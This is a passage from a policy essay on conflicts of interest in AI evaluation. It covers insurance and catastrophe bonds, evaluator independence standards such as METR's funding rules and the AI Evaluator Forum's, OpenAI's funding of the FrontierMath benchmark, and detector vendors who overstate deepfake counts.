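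One answer is to estimate the risk without waiting for disasters. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory programme for developers whose models exceed a certain amount of effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Developers would pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk, which independent experts would help to model. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size. The experts would also need something to base their estimates on, so the programme would still need good evaluators whom the developers didn't control.

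Another difficulty is that no insurer has enough money to cover the worst cases. An insurer liable for at most $1 billion bears only 1% of the loss from a $100 billion disaster, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Its managers might also collect premiums for years and retire before anything went wrong.

Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends, would deal with part of this problem. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. The money would be available when victims needed it, but investors would be no better than insurers at judging how likely the catastrophe was.

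Mandatory insurance is more promising for smaller harms that happen often enough to produce data, such as fraud with cloned voices. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the price will depend mostly on the evaluator's judgement. It would still help to have an evaluator whose client loses money if the judgement is too optimistic.

### What independence rules leave out

Some evaluators avoid fees. METR, a non-profit, is funded mainly by donations and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from the employees of frontier developers. It also promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it can't remove.

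METR does accept access to models and many free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. At the prices that Anthropic set for Claude Mythos Preview, an evaluator that had the model read 20 billion tokens and write 4 billion would owe $1 million. Access matters even more because, unlike tokens, a company's internal records aren't for sale. Refusing fees doesn't remove the worry about future invitations, which the investigators at OpenAI admitted to having.

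METR is one of twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets three financial rules for evaluators that work inside frontier companies. They shouldn't be owned or controlled by the companies, have other significant business with them, or accept any reward that depends on the findings. The Forum also wants each company to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make a lenient one easier to notice.

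These rules would let a developer pay a flat fee. That removes the crudest incentive, a bonus for favorable results, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again. METR is stricter and refuses company money, but a whole industry could hardly survive on donations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that pure independence is "nearly impossible" at present. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN says there that paid work will always make people doubt an auditor's impartiality, so someone has to accredit the auditors.

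The Forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several gaps in it. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for a developer, used to consult for one or are waiting for a job offer. It requires evaluators to disclose when a developer's competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the standard can't stop a company from using future access as a reward.

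The pending job offer is the easiest gap to close. An evaluator who expects a developer to quadruple their salary has a stronger incentive to please that developer than almost any fee could provide, so a waiting period before they can join would help. Past employment is a harder case, because so much of the expertise comes from the developers. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the chief executive of one member organisation was once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. A former employee may be loyal to the company, but may also know where to look for problems and want to find them.

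Bak-Coleman also objects that many of the Forum's members depend on donors from effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often fear that AI could destroy humanity. These donors might prefer alarming findings, while donors with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring ones. We can't tell from a list of donors which influence is stronger, or whether either has changed a result. Full disclosure would at least let readers look for a pattern across many reports.

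### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer that pays for a test can gain influence even if it doesn't pay for a particular result. The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

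Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI then advertised that o3 had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role.

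None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI also helped pay for a test that Epoch AI can run on any company's model, and Epoch AI can freely publish the results. But readers who saw the score in December 2024 could not have known that the company being tested owned the test.

The 50 problems with secret solutions are a useful but limited safeguard. A model that can really solve 25% of the problems should solve about 12 of the 50, while one that can solve only 2% should solve about one, so the difference would be obvious. But 50 problems are too few to show whether seeing the solutions had raised a model's true score from 20% to 25%. Epoch AI has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. For a test of dangerous capabilities, having someone other than the developers own the questions would be better still.

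### Developers that invest in defence

Developers also invest in companies that protect people from the misuse of AI. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up working on defences against biological threats. Earlier that year the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI manages, co-led a $43 million investment in Adaptive Security, which trains companies' staff to resist deepfake calls and similar scams.

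There is a good case for such investments. A developer can give a defence company early warning of what its next model can do, much as voice companies already do for Reality Defender. Defence companies also need money before the first serious attack, while they still have few customers. People who think developers should pay for the risks they create may welcome these investments as a first step.

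The main drawback is that a defence company partly owned by a developer is no longer clearly an outside party. It might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about that developer's model, and rival developers might not want to share their unreleased models with it. A small stake needn't stop the company from doing good work, but a regulator shouldn't count its tests of that developer's models as independent.

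Critics may also object that the developer profits from both the dangerous capability and its detector. That profit is unlikely to change how a large developer behaves. If it owned 10% of a company that sells defences against deepfakes, and a wave of deepfakes added $500 million to that company's value, the developer would gain $50 million, but a scandal over its own generator could easily cost it more.

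### Sellers who gain from fear

A company that sells detectors has the opposite bias from a developer, because people buy more protection when the danger looks greater. It can exaggerate without saying anything false. Suppose a tool with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% scans a million images, of which 1,000 are fake. It flags about 50,900 images, but only 950 of them are fake. If the seller announces that it has found 50,900 suspected deepfakes, most readers will think the problem is about fifty times as large as it is.

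A seller can also set a low threshold so that its tool flags more items and looks more effective. Customers who have to deal with the false alarms, such as DNA sellers, eventually notice them, but members of the public who only read the announcement never will. This bias also affects the debate about who should build detectors, since many people who warn that developers can't be trusted to test themselves work for organisations that would get the job instead.

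The return visits used in Gujarat would work here too. An independent laboratory could take a random sample of the items a tool flagged, check how many were fake, and publish the share. Among 400 items flagged by the tool above, it would expect to find only seven or eight fakes.
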